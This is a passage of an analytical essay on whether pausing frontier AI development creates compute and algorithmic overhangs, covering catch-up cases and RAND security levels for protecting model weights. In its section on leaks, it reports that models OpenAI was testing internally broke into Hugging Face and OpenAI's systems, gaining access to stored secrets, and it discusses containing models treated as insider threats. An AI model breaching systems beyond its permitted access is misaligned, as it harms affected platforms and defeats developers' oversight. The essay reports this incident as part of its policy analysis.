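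| Cap and weak research ban, chip sales flat | 3.4× | 3.4× | 11× | 0.9 |
| Cap, weak research ban and no new chips | 1× | 3.4× | 3.4× | 0.4 |

Over three years, even the loosest of these regimes stores up less than three years of progress. Training runs have been growing faster than the world's stock of chips because leading developers spent more and took a larger share, and a pause interrupts that. To return to the old trend, a project would need everything in the top row plus about seven times its previous share of the chips. An American project that took every chip in the country would come close, with 2.9 years of progress.

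The old trend might not have lasted even without a pause. Epoch gives the example of two companies that together start with 20 per cent of the world's chips and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80 per cent within five years, after which they could grow only as fast as chip production. If growth in training compute had slowed to 2.6-fold a year anyway, the 475-fold gain would equal the full three years of progress.

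Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress makes little difference to the estimates, because faster progress increases both the stored gain and the yearly progress it is measured against. Across the range given by Ho and colleagues, the top row varies only from 2.1 to 2.4 years. The estimates are more sensitive to the assumption that research continues at its usual pace during a pause. If algorithmic progress slowed to the 1.9-fold a year implied by Patel and Han's small experiments, while the yearly progress used for comparison stayed at 15-fold, the top row would fall to 1.8 years.

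Under a simple cap on training runs, developers would use the 27-fold improvement in algorithms gradually, in runs below the cap. Only the gain in chips, worth 1.1 years, would arrive all at once when the cap ended. A regime like Plan A, which would allow research but forbid the use of the most powerful results, would store up both gains.

A limit on pretraining loss, which Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt until they can monitor their models better, would let even more progress through, because the later stages of training do not affect that loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, scores on a general capability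 index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

A limit that slows progress by half stores up less than a complete halt, but some still accumulates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, companies held at a limit would push harder on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and could use the time to find better training methods. Those methods would be ready when the limit was lifted.

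### Would companies keep buying chips?

The table shows how much the estimates depend on chip sales. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* predicts that a pause would reduce those sales, while its critics expect continued use of existing models to sustain them.

Current figures mostly support the critics. The leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI chips, and much of the rest is used to run smaller models, recommend videos and advertisements, or serve cloud customers. A cap on frontier training wouldn't affect most of that work. Existing models also have plenty of unmet demand. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent from the start of 2026 to May, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* projects a shortage soon if trends continue, particularly for AI agents that handle long tasks.

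But some of this demand depends on models getting better. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 as customers took up its models for programming and other long tasks, and a pause in frontier development would bring fewer such surges. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If models stopped improving while efficiency kept rising, customers would need fewer chips for the same work, and sales would hold up only if people used the models for much more work.

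Companies could also lose the funding they need to expand. By mid-2026 the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies spending at that rate need reserves or outside finance to keep expanding. Investors drawn by the prospect of far more powerful AI might withdraw soon after a moratorium began.

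Still, only a severe slump in chip sales would prevent an overhang. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 4 million of them in the last quarter. If quarterly sales stayed at that level for three years, they would add 48 million and bring the stock to 3.4 times its starting size. That is equivalent to growth of 1.5-fold a year, so the low estimate for chips already assumes that sales stop growing. If sales halved, the stock would still more than double, and with research continuing at its usual pace, the stored gain would be worth about 1.5 years.

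The essay is right that recent growth shouldn't be projected through a pause. But weak demand only slows the accumulation of computing power, and a regime would have to limit chip production to stop it. This would be easier because the industry is unusually concentrated. TSMC alone makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out. China's chip factories would be harder to bring under control.

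### Why stored chips might not produce better AI at once

New chips usually come into use a quarter or two after they are sold. This lag would affect only the latest deliveries, since most earlier chips would already be serving customers in data centres.

Linking the chips together could take longer. Chips training a model have to exchange results constantly, whereas chips running a model for customers can work in small, separate groups. Data centres built under a ban on large training runs might therefore lack the fast connections that training needs, and they might also be smaller. The computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is faster than the world total has grown. But much of the reason to build such large sites would disappear if nobody could train a frontier model in them. China would start further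 behind, since Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

Data could hold developers back too. Collections of text are easy to stockpile and copy, and people could keep improving them throughout a pause. Reinforcement learning is harder to prepare for because it needs tasks of the right difficulty and reliable ways to grade the answers. Tasks written for models three years earlier might be too easy to teach a much larger model anything new.

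Large training runs can also fail. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI's sudden improvement came from what amounts to a small overhang. In gw's account, the company failed for two years to scale up pretraining while its research and supply of chips kept growing. It solved the problem around March 2026 with a model called Spud, and within another five or six months it had trained GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

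If gw is right, a few unsolved technical problems can leave chips and skilled staff unused for a long time, and much of the benefit can arrive within six months once they are solved. But OpenAI had never stopped working on those problems. After a strict moratorium, developers would face them with teams that hadn't attempted a large training run for years.

Nobody knows how much skill developers would lose during a long pause, because no leading developer has stopped for that long and then restarted. Some researchers would have retired or changed fields, and those who joined during the pause would have learned on small models. A monopoly would avoid this problem, since its staff would still be training frontier models and could take their knowledge to new employers if it broke up. A country that had secretly kept a team working would also be ready to restart sooner than competitors that had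 obeyed the rules.

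## What past AI catch-ups show about the speed of a jump

No pause in AI development has yet been completed, so the nearest evidence comes from cases where someone suddenly used spare computing power, spare money or a newly public idea. Each case resembles part of what might follow a collapse.

### Modern chess software on old computers

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 chips designed for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the LessWrong user hippke (2020) tested how much computing power better software would have needed for the same feat. hippke simulated 10,000 matches of Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. To imitate an older computer, hippke cut the number of positions the program could search in each game.

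The chess program Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400 on the Elo scale of playing strength when run on a 2019 computer. Its rating fell to Kasparov's 2,850 when it was slowed to 68 million instructions per second, and a desktop processor introduced in 1994 could run 70 million. Better software was equivalent to at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

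This is roughly what a software overhang would look like if the banned software needed no training. Anyone who had obtained Stockfish in 1994 could have installed it the same day. A defector that knew banned techniques for running existing models more efficiently would be in a similar position, whereas better training methods would help only after a new training run. But the factor of 100 to 1,000 reflects about two decades of programming, and a pause of a few years would probably create a smaller overhang.

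Chess may also be an unusually favourable case. Leela Chess Zero, whose neural network makes it closer to modern AI, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old machine, and some old computers couldn't run such a network at all. Similarly, AI software written for the newest chips might be of little use to a defector with older ones. Gwern, a writer who collects such examples, lists a 2020 experiment by Fichte and colleagues in which the performance of programs that solve logic puzzles had improved only about 2.5-fold since 2000, with software contributing slightly more than hardware.

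### The money nobody spent after GPT-3

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, published in July 2020 shortly after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, Andy Jones argued that the world already had an overhang of money and chips. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Jones predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

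The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took years. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about 67 times as many as GPT-3. Spending grew by a smaller factor. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a cost of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 and up to $100 million for GPT-4. The upper figure is a tenth of the $1 billion that Jones had thought plausible straight away.

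Jones had listed several things that might slow developers down. Linking 500,000 chips is much harder than linking 500, and if several companies scaled up at once, they could exhaust Nvidia's supply. But nine months later Jones conceded that the main difficulty had been convincing the people who controlled the budgets. One commenter on the post had expected this, arguing that Google and DeepMind had the money and expertise but did not believe that making models bigger would be enough.

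The catch-up to GPT-3 is a poor guide to how eagerly developers would restart after a pause. Nobody would need convincing that larger models would be much more powerful, since governments would have imposed the pause because they believed this, and companies would have spent years planning for its end. The GPT-3 case is more relevant to regimes that stop chip production, because companies leaving one would again have to wait for chips.

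### How much a large cluster helps

xAI shows how fast a newcomer with plenty of chips can move. Elon Musk launched the company in July 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Its Colossus data centre started up in the summer of 2024, and xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Grok 4 scored 147, level with OpenAI's o3 from April. xAI had gone from nothing to roughly the frontier in two years, and it needed only about a year once it had the cluster. OpenAI moved ahead again four weeks later with GPT-5, which scored 150.

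Meta made a similar recovery. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick was about 11 points behind Google's best model, and a year later its Muse Spark was under three points behind OpenAI's. Part of that gain came from adopting reasoning, which Llama 4 lacked, but the recovery still suggests that a company with chips and money can make up a large gap in a year.

More chips don't always help so much. Training Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 100 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Neither was a reasoning model. Yet in Epoch AI's comparison, Grok 3 scored 138.7 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Non-reasoning models had been improving by about six points a year, so Grok 3's hundredfold advantage in computing power gave it a lead of less than five months.

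According to the investment firm Bridgewater, Google successfully scaled up pretraining with Gemini 3 in November 2025, while OpenAI was still struggling to do so. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost four points higher than GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier. OpenAI caught up within about three weeks with GPT-5.2, which it must already have been developing.

Google soon fell back. By July 2026, the gap between Google DeepMind and its two main rivals had "widened dramatically", according to SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that follows the chip industry. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had plenty of money; FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, puts its capital spending at about $205 billion.

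Alphabet confirmed in July that it had begun its largest pretraining run yet, for Gemini 4, and Gemini 4 Argon was on general release by 13 October, five months before the earliest date in FutureSearch's August forecast range. Argon scored above the trend on Google DeepMind's internal capability index. The company credited more computing power and organisational investment, and reported no significant speed-up from using AI in its research, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

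Whichever explanation is right, Argon suggests that an experienced team with its data centres ready can use a large stock of chips to build a better model in a few months. But Argon entered Artificial Analysis's independent ranking in only ninth place, so such a gain may achieve little against rivals who are still improving their models. The same gain would help a defector from a moratorium much more, because its rivals would have stopped. However, the defector's staff might be out of practice, unlike Google's team.

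### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It kept the training method largely secret, but competitors could now see that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, just over four months after the preview and about a month after the full version of o1. On Epoch's index, R1 scored roughly midway between o1-mini, the smaller model OpenAI launched with the preview, and the full o1.

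The jump from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 is probably the closest match to the sudden release of a software overhang. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which it had finished only weeks earlier. Epoch's estimates for the two models suggest that the extra training used about a fifth as much computing power as had already gone into V3. The score rose by about six points, as much as models without reasoning had been gaining in a year. The technique needed no new chips, and developers could have applied it to earlier models if they had known how.

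Alibaba also released a preview of a reasoning model within 11 weeks of OpenAI's, and xAI, Anthropic and Google had released theirs by the end of March 2025. Including DeepSeek, at least five competitors had adopted the idea in under seven months. If a regime had banned a technique like this and then collapsed, developers might move even faster, because many would already have written descriptions of the method. However, DeepSeek's four months is not a clean measure of catch-up time, since it may have been working on reasoning before it saw o1.

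The gains from reasoning models have built up over time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared. Developers kept getting more out of the technique by training longer and on harder tasks. Lifting a ban on a technique after a pause might therefore produce an early jump, followed by several years of faster progress.

### How far behind are the followers?

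The closer developers are to one another when a regime begins, the more of them could restart near the frontier when it ends. Most measurements of the gap between developers compare leading American models, whose weights are secret, with Chinese models or with "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

Epoch and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have measured the lag. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in the table are open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

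| Measurement | Followers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

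The shorter estimates are probably too short. Epoch got its four-month figure by counting a follower as caught up once the leading model was no longer significantly better. Over the same period the average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Followers also look better on public tests, which they can practise for. V4 Pro was only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which are not public. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found lags of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the true gap may be wider than these tests show.

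Seven or eight months is a reasonable overall figure, and eight developers are within it or close to it. In Epoch's figures for May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had models that scored above 155. Models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai scored between 149 and 152, around the level GPT-5 had reached the previous August. The eighth developer is DeepSeek, which CAISI also placed level with GPT-5. More may be close behind, since *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States but dozens of strong developers in China.

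A regime that capped the leaders' capability while letting others catch up could therefore erase most of their lead in its first year. When it collapsed, perhaps eight or more companies would start from the same point, but not all of them would have enough chips to go much further. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so its companies might have to pool their data centres, which would reduce the number of separate attempts.

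Some of the followers' speed may also depend on having a leader to learn from. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts also credit the companies with using their chips more efficiently. Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, doesn't require stolen weights. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) listed export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months.

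### Wider access and higher performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown offer a theory of why followers keep catching up without overtaking. In their model, the performance a developer can reach depends on how much it spends on computing and on how efficiently chips and algorithms turn that money into performance. Greater efficiency has two effects:

- **The access effect** lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.
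- **The performance effect** raises the level that each developer can reach for the same money. The biggest spenders can therefore stay ahead even as their old achievements become cheap to copy.

Together, these effects imply that the biggest spenders will usually discover a dangerous capability first and others will reach it later. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences depend heavily on the time in between, when the leaders can assess the danger, warn others and build protective tools.

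That time could pass while a regime is in force. Suppose a leader has ten times as much computing power as its nearest rival, and a dangerous capability currently needs ten times as much as the leader has. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and nobody buys more chips, the leader can reach the capability after about 2.1 years and the rival after 4.2. Now suppose a regime prevents both from training a model with that capability but lets them share better algorithms. If the regime collapses after 4.2 years, both can start training immediately, and the leader no longer has its two-year head start.

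The leader in this example keeps its performance advantage, because it could now train a model with ten times the computing power that the dangerous capability requires. A stronger model might help it defend against the rival's system, but is little help against some threats. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where even a very capable AI might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one had designed.

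The example assumes that every developer has the same algorithms, which is no longer true. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Better methods now spread mainly through staff changing employers, leaks and independent discovery by competitors. A regime that required companies to publish their research, as Plan A would, could therefore help followers more than an ordinary market does.

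### Catching up is easier than exploring

In most of these cases, developers were following a leader. DeepSeek knew that reasoning models worked before it released R1, and xAI could hire people who had trained large models elsewhere. They could also compare their results with the leader's and avoid approaches that it had abandoned. A developer leaving a long moratorium could follow others only up to the level of the best model that existed when the moratorium began. Beyond that, nobody would know which methods worked at the new scale.

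Epoch's data fits this distinction. Chinese developers have repeatedly come within months of the leading American models, but every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Limited access to chips explains part of this. Exploring also seems to be harder than catching up, since OpenAI's attempts to scale up pretraining stalled even though it had money, chips and experienced staff. The four months between o1 and R1 are not a good estimate of how long developers would need to make an equally large advance that no one had made before.

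The followers' record is a better guide to the collapse of a monopoly, because the monopoly's best model would already exist. Other developers would know roughly what it could do, even without its weights. If they could also hire the monopoly's staff or query the model, they would be in much the same position as DeepSeek in 2024. With enough chips, some might match the model within months.

Developers after a collapse might also have far more chips than these followers did. DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. After a three-year pause with no limit on chip sales, even second-tier companies might have more chips than any leader had when it began.

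## Security studies and incidents: stolen or leaked model weights

A company with plenty of chips could have a model running on them much sooner if it copied the weights of a finished model instead of developing its own. Every follower that has caught up so far had to choose a design, pay for a training run and wait for it to finish.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two things that a thief needs besides the weights. One is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. The other is enough computing power to run the model, whose cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By comparison, training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million.

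### What a thief could do at once

A thief could run the model for any purpose, and the company that made it could neither monitor the requests nor cut off access. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) warns that thieves can also remove the safety training that a developer added before release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on AI companies' defences, reports that the companies keep internal versions of their models without safeguards for research and testing. A thief who stole one of these versions would have no safeguards to remove.

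The thief could also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training, as DeepSeek showed when it built R1 from V3. A thief who knew a technique the owner had not used might therefore improve on the original.

Of the uses of a stolen model, AI research matters most for a regime's survival. If the model could do a good researcher's work, the thief could run thousands of copies to look for better algorithms, and this might start an intelligence explosion outside the regime's control.

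A thief with only the weights would find it hard to build the next model without the training code, the data and engineers with experience of large runs. The thief might also lack a cluster with fast enough connections. Copies of the stolen model could help write the code, but running them would leave fewer chips for experiments.

A thief who has only the weights might later learn the methods used to produce them. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that weights can reveal some of these methods. Methods are also harder to protect than weights, since they sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. The study identifies 44 ways of obtaining them, and its experts rated human weaknesses as easy for every kind of attacker to exploit.

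### How many copies could run?

Suppose the stolen model takes up one terabyte. Frontier models had already reached terabytes by 2024, according to RAND. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips would hold the weights and 16 would leave some room for the text the model is working on. If one copy running on 16 chips can handle 50 tasks at a time, writing 25 tokens a second on each, it would do the work of 50 separate AI agents. A four-terabyte model would need about 64 chips for the same output.

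| H100 chips | Agents from a 1-terabyte model | Agents from a 4-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 | None |
| 10,000 | 31,250 | 7,800 |
| 100,000 | 312,500 | 78,100 |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, because the number of tasks a copy can handle depends on the model's design and task length. At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, each agent would cost less than 50 cents an hour.

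Running at 40 per cent of their peak, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and only a team that already had the code, data and skill could attempt it. With stolen weights, the same chips could be running 31,250 agents within days. Theft therefore turns a hardware overhang into working AI without the training delay that would otherwise give other parties time to respond.

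The overhang also makes the theft worse. If the thief's stock of chips grew 17.6-fold during a three-year pause, as the world's stock would at recent rates, the thief could run 550,000 agents instead of 31,250.

Running a model is also easier to hide than training one, because the chips can be spread over many small sites. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A thief could run 50 agents on one cluster of that size, and 5,000 on a hundred of them in different places. Five thousand agents are probably too few to threaten a regime by themselves, but they could be enough for a serious cyberattack.

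### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack many targets at random |
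| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

The step from SL4 to SL5 is large. The top states can mount the standard operations covered by SL4 more than 100 times a year, but they reserve the full effort covered by SL5 for a handful of targets. A project building the world's most powerful AI would presumably be one of those targets.

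Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, since a state may know of flaws that nobody else has discovered. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is in use. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

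The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, a step some considered unnecessary or unworkable.

Model weights are harder to steal when the files are large and the data centre's outgoing connections are slow, because copying them takes longer. Plan A would cap the data leaving its research data centres at about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy, even if the thief used all the permitted bandwidth. RAND's experts also disagreed about such caps, with some considering them extremely useful and others expecting them to fail or to interfere with legitimate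 work.

### Where the AI companies stand

AI companies do not publish their security levels, so outsiders can only estimate them. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading companies at roughly SL3, with some SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run on some systems and limits how much data can leave its network.

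If these estimates are right, the companies can probably stop criminals but not a determined state. States would also be the main threat to a regime, because they have both the motive to break out and enough chips to use stolen weights.

SL3 may also offer less protection than it did in 2024. AI models can now find and exploit software flaws, and the essay suggests they may rival some of the best-resourced attackers. The average time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A criminal group with good AI tools might therefore defeat defences that RAND's experts designed to stop a weaker one.

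A pause in frontier development could help defenders catch up. Some of the work needed for SL5 takes years, such as building secure facilities and checking where every piece of hardware comes from. During a pause, the models that attackers use would improve more slowly, and companies would have less reason to put speed before security. Brundage explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if one company alone sharply tightens its security, its research and product releases slow down. That slowdown matters much less if the whole industry has stopped.

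### Leaks and break-ins since 2023

The best-known leak of model weights involved Meta's language model LLaMA. In early March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights with approved researchers, someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4 in performance. RAND counts LLaMA, and arguably the Mistral model, among the most capable models of their time, and describes such leaks as irreversible.

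Both leaks happened after the developer had shared the weights outside its own systems, with researchers in one case and an early customer in the other. A monopoly that sent copies to each of its partner countries would run the same risk. Leaks like these also release a model to everyone, so they could produce as many new frontier projects as there are owners of enough chips. Theft by a state is likely to produce one, because the government will probably keep the weights to itself.

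Later incidents have mostly exposed information or access rather than weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned details of its technology. Thiergart cites a case from 2024 in which a Google engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design. Anthropic had three lapses in the spring of 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*:

- In March, a wrongly configured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model that the company had not yet announced.
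- Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.
- In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began.

The people who gained access to Mythos Preview could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not obtain its weights. Anthropic could therefore cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

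In September 2026, US agencies attributed distillation on a much larger scale to six Chinese companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of industrial-scale campaigns to extract the capabilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies also said the Chinese government may have known, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Copying a model's answers is slower than stealing its weights, because the copier still has to train their own model. A monopoly could prevent this copying by not selling access to its best models, but it would lose the income and the public would lose much of the benefit.

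The intruder can also be an AI model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and gained access to hundreds of stored secrets, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Nobody has reported that they copied their own weights, but the break-ins showed that a model under test can get past its developer's defences. Thiergart recommends treating advanced models as a new kind of insider threat, and expects strong containment to delay a superintelligent model rather than hold it indefinitely.

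The public record probably understates the danger from states. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Skilled intruders often stay hidden for years, and a government that had stolen a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the lack of a confirmed theft of a leading closed model is only weak evidence that none has happened.

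### Would one project be safer than several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leans against centralisation because it would concentrate power, but reaches no conclusion about how centralisation would affect security.

One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any single company, and more direct access to the government's best protection. That access would be a substantial advantage, because RAND found that the highest level of security probably requires state help.

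But governments could protect several companies too. The think tank IFP has proposed a national effort to reach SL5 that would not require the companies to merge. Forethought says a government could also set strict standards and leave companies to meet them, since they would have strong financial reasons to do so. Research that made good security cheaper would help several separate projects more than a single large one, which could afford good security anyway.

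A single project would be a more valuable target, so Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks sooner, perhaps before its defences were ready. One reader replied that an early theft would do little harm if the models were not yet dangerous or able to automate AI research. Forethought answered that the models might become dangerous before strong security was in place, whether or not the projects had merged.

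Merging AI projects might not reduce the number of insiders who could be bribed or blackmailed. In Forethought's example, a government project with 1,000 employees replaces three companies with 100 each, which more than triples that number. A reader objected that a fair comparison would hold total resources constant. On that basis, merging should reduce the exposure, because defenders would have to check one collection of software instead of three.

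A monopoly that only absorbed the existing companies would probably be easier to defend, while one that a government expanded to beat a rival might not be. However, the number of people with access to the weights matters more than the total number of staff, and a project of 1,000 people could restrict access to 30 of them. Restricting access works less well for algorithms, because many researchers need to know them to do their jobs.

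Running a monopoly like a secret weapons programme would be difficult. Thiergart notes that AI companies depend on many foreign staff, that US security clearances take too long for the industry, and that dividing information strictly between teams would slow research too much. A multinational project would have an even harder problem, because the governments most likely to steal from it might be members. They would have less need to steal while they shared in the project's benefits, but a member that expected the project to collapse would have a strong reason to copy the weights beforehand.

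Consolidation also makes sabotage more tempting. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a US national project might work, warns that frontier research is vulnerable to sabotage as well as espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. An attack on one of several companies would leave the others working, but an attack on a monopoly could stop all authorised development while covert projects carried on.

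One well-protected project is probably safer against criminals and lone insiders, but the case is much weaker against a major state, whose motive to steal would grow along with the defences. Forethought similarly concludes that centralisation is more likely to limit the spread of weights to many groups than to stop China from taking them. If so, a theft from a monopoly would be more likely to create one powerful rival than the many developers that the overhang objection usually describes.

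### How much would leak under different transparency rules?

A regime that allows research has to decide who may see it. More openness lets outside experts check whether a system is safe, but it also helps covert projects. A Plan A co-author from the AI Futures Project has estimated how much progress would leak to covert projects under three possible rules.

**Total research transparency** would make almost all algorithms and training code public but keep the weights and some data secret. Under **filtered transparency**, selected auditors and researchers would work in isolation for long periods and release only approved reports about safety. **Algorithmic security** would also isolate them, but would allow almost no communication with the outside.

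| Rule | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The co-author's table labels the figures for algorithms and data "defended", but they must be the shares leaked, because only that reading reproduces the totals. The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which a covert project can obtain only by stealing weights. Under total research transparency, half of 67 per cent plus half of 10 per cent comes to about 38 per cent. If 67 per cent were defended instead, the total would be about 22 per cent, and the most would leak under the most secretive rule.

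These are rough guesses, and the Plan A team says that its members are not security experts. The averages also obscure the fact that algorithms can leak a few at a time, whereas a working set of weights is stolen whole or not at all. In the first row, weights contribute only 5 of the 38 percentage points, but a single successful theft would give the thief a complete model, including the benefit of any algorithms that had remained secret.

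Secrecy also keeps safety information from the wider world. The same co-author estimates that outsiders would have 90 per cent of the information relevant to safety decisions under total research transparency, 40 per cent under filtered transparency and none under algorithmic security. Plan A prefers total transparency because it considers bad regulation a greater worry than covert projects, and it would limit the damage from openness by slowing the discovery of new algorithms. A moratorium that actually stopped research would avoid the choice between secrecy and openness, since there would be no new methods to leak.

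### How long stolen weights stay valuable

In today's market, stolen weights soon lose much of their value. Open-weight models are only seven or eight months behind the leading model, so a stolen copy of it would outperform the free alternatives for less than a year. The leading model's owner would probably have released a stronger one in the meantime.

A consolidation regime removes the protection that comes from stolen weights quickly going out of date. Under a moratorium, nobody may train a better model, so stolen weights could remain at the frontier for as long as everyone else obeyed. They would also become more useful each year if chips became cheaper and more plentiful. Under a monopoly, the stolen model would fall behind the project's newest one, but it could remain the best model outside the project for years because the law would keep others from building a better one. Weights would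 therefore have to stay secure for as long as the regime lasted, rather than for only months as they do today.

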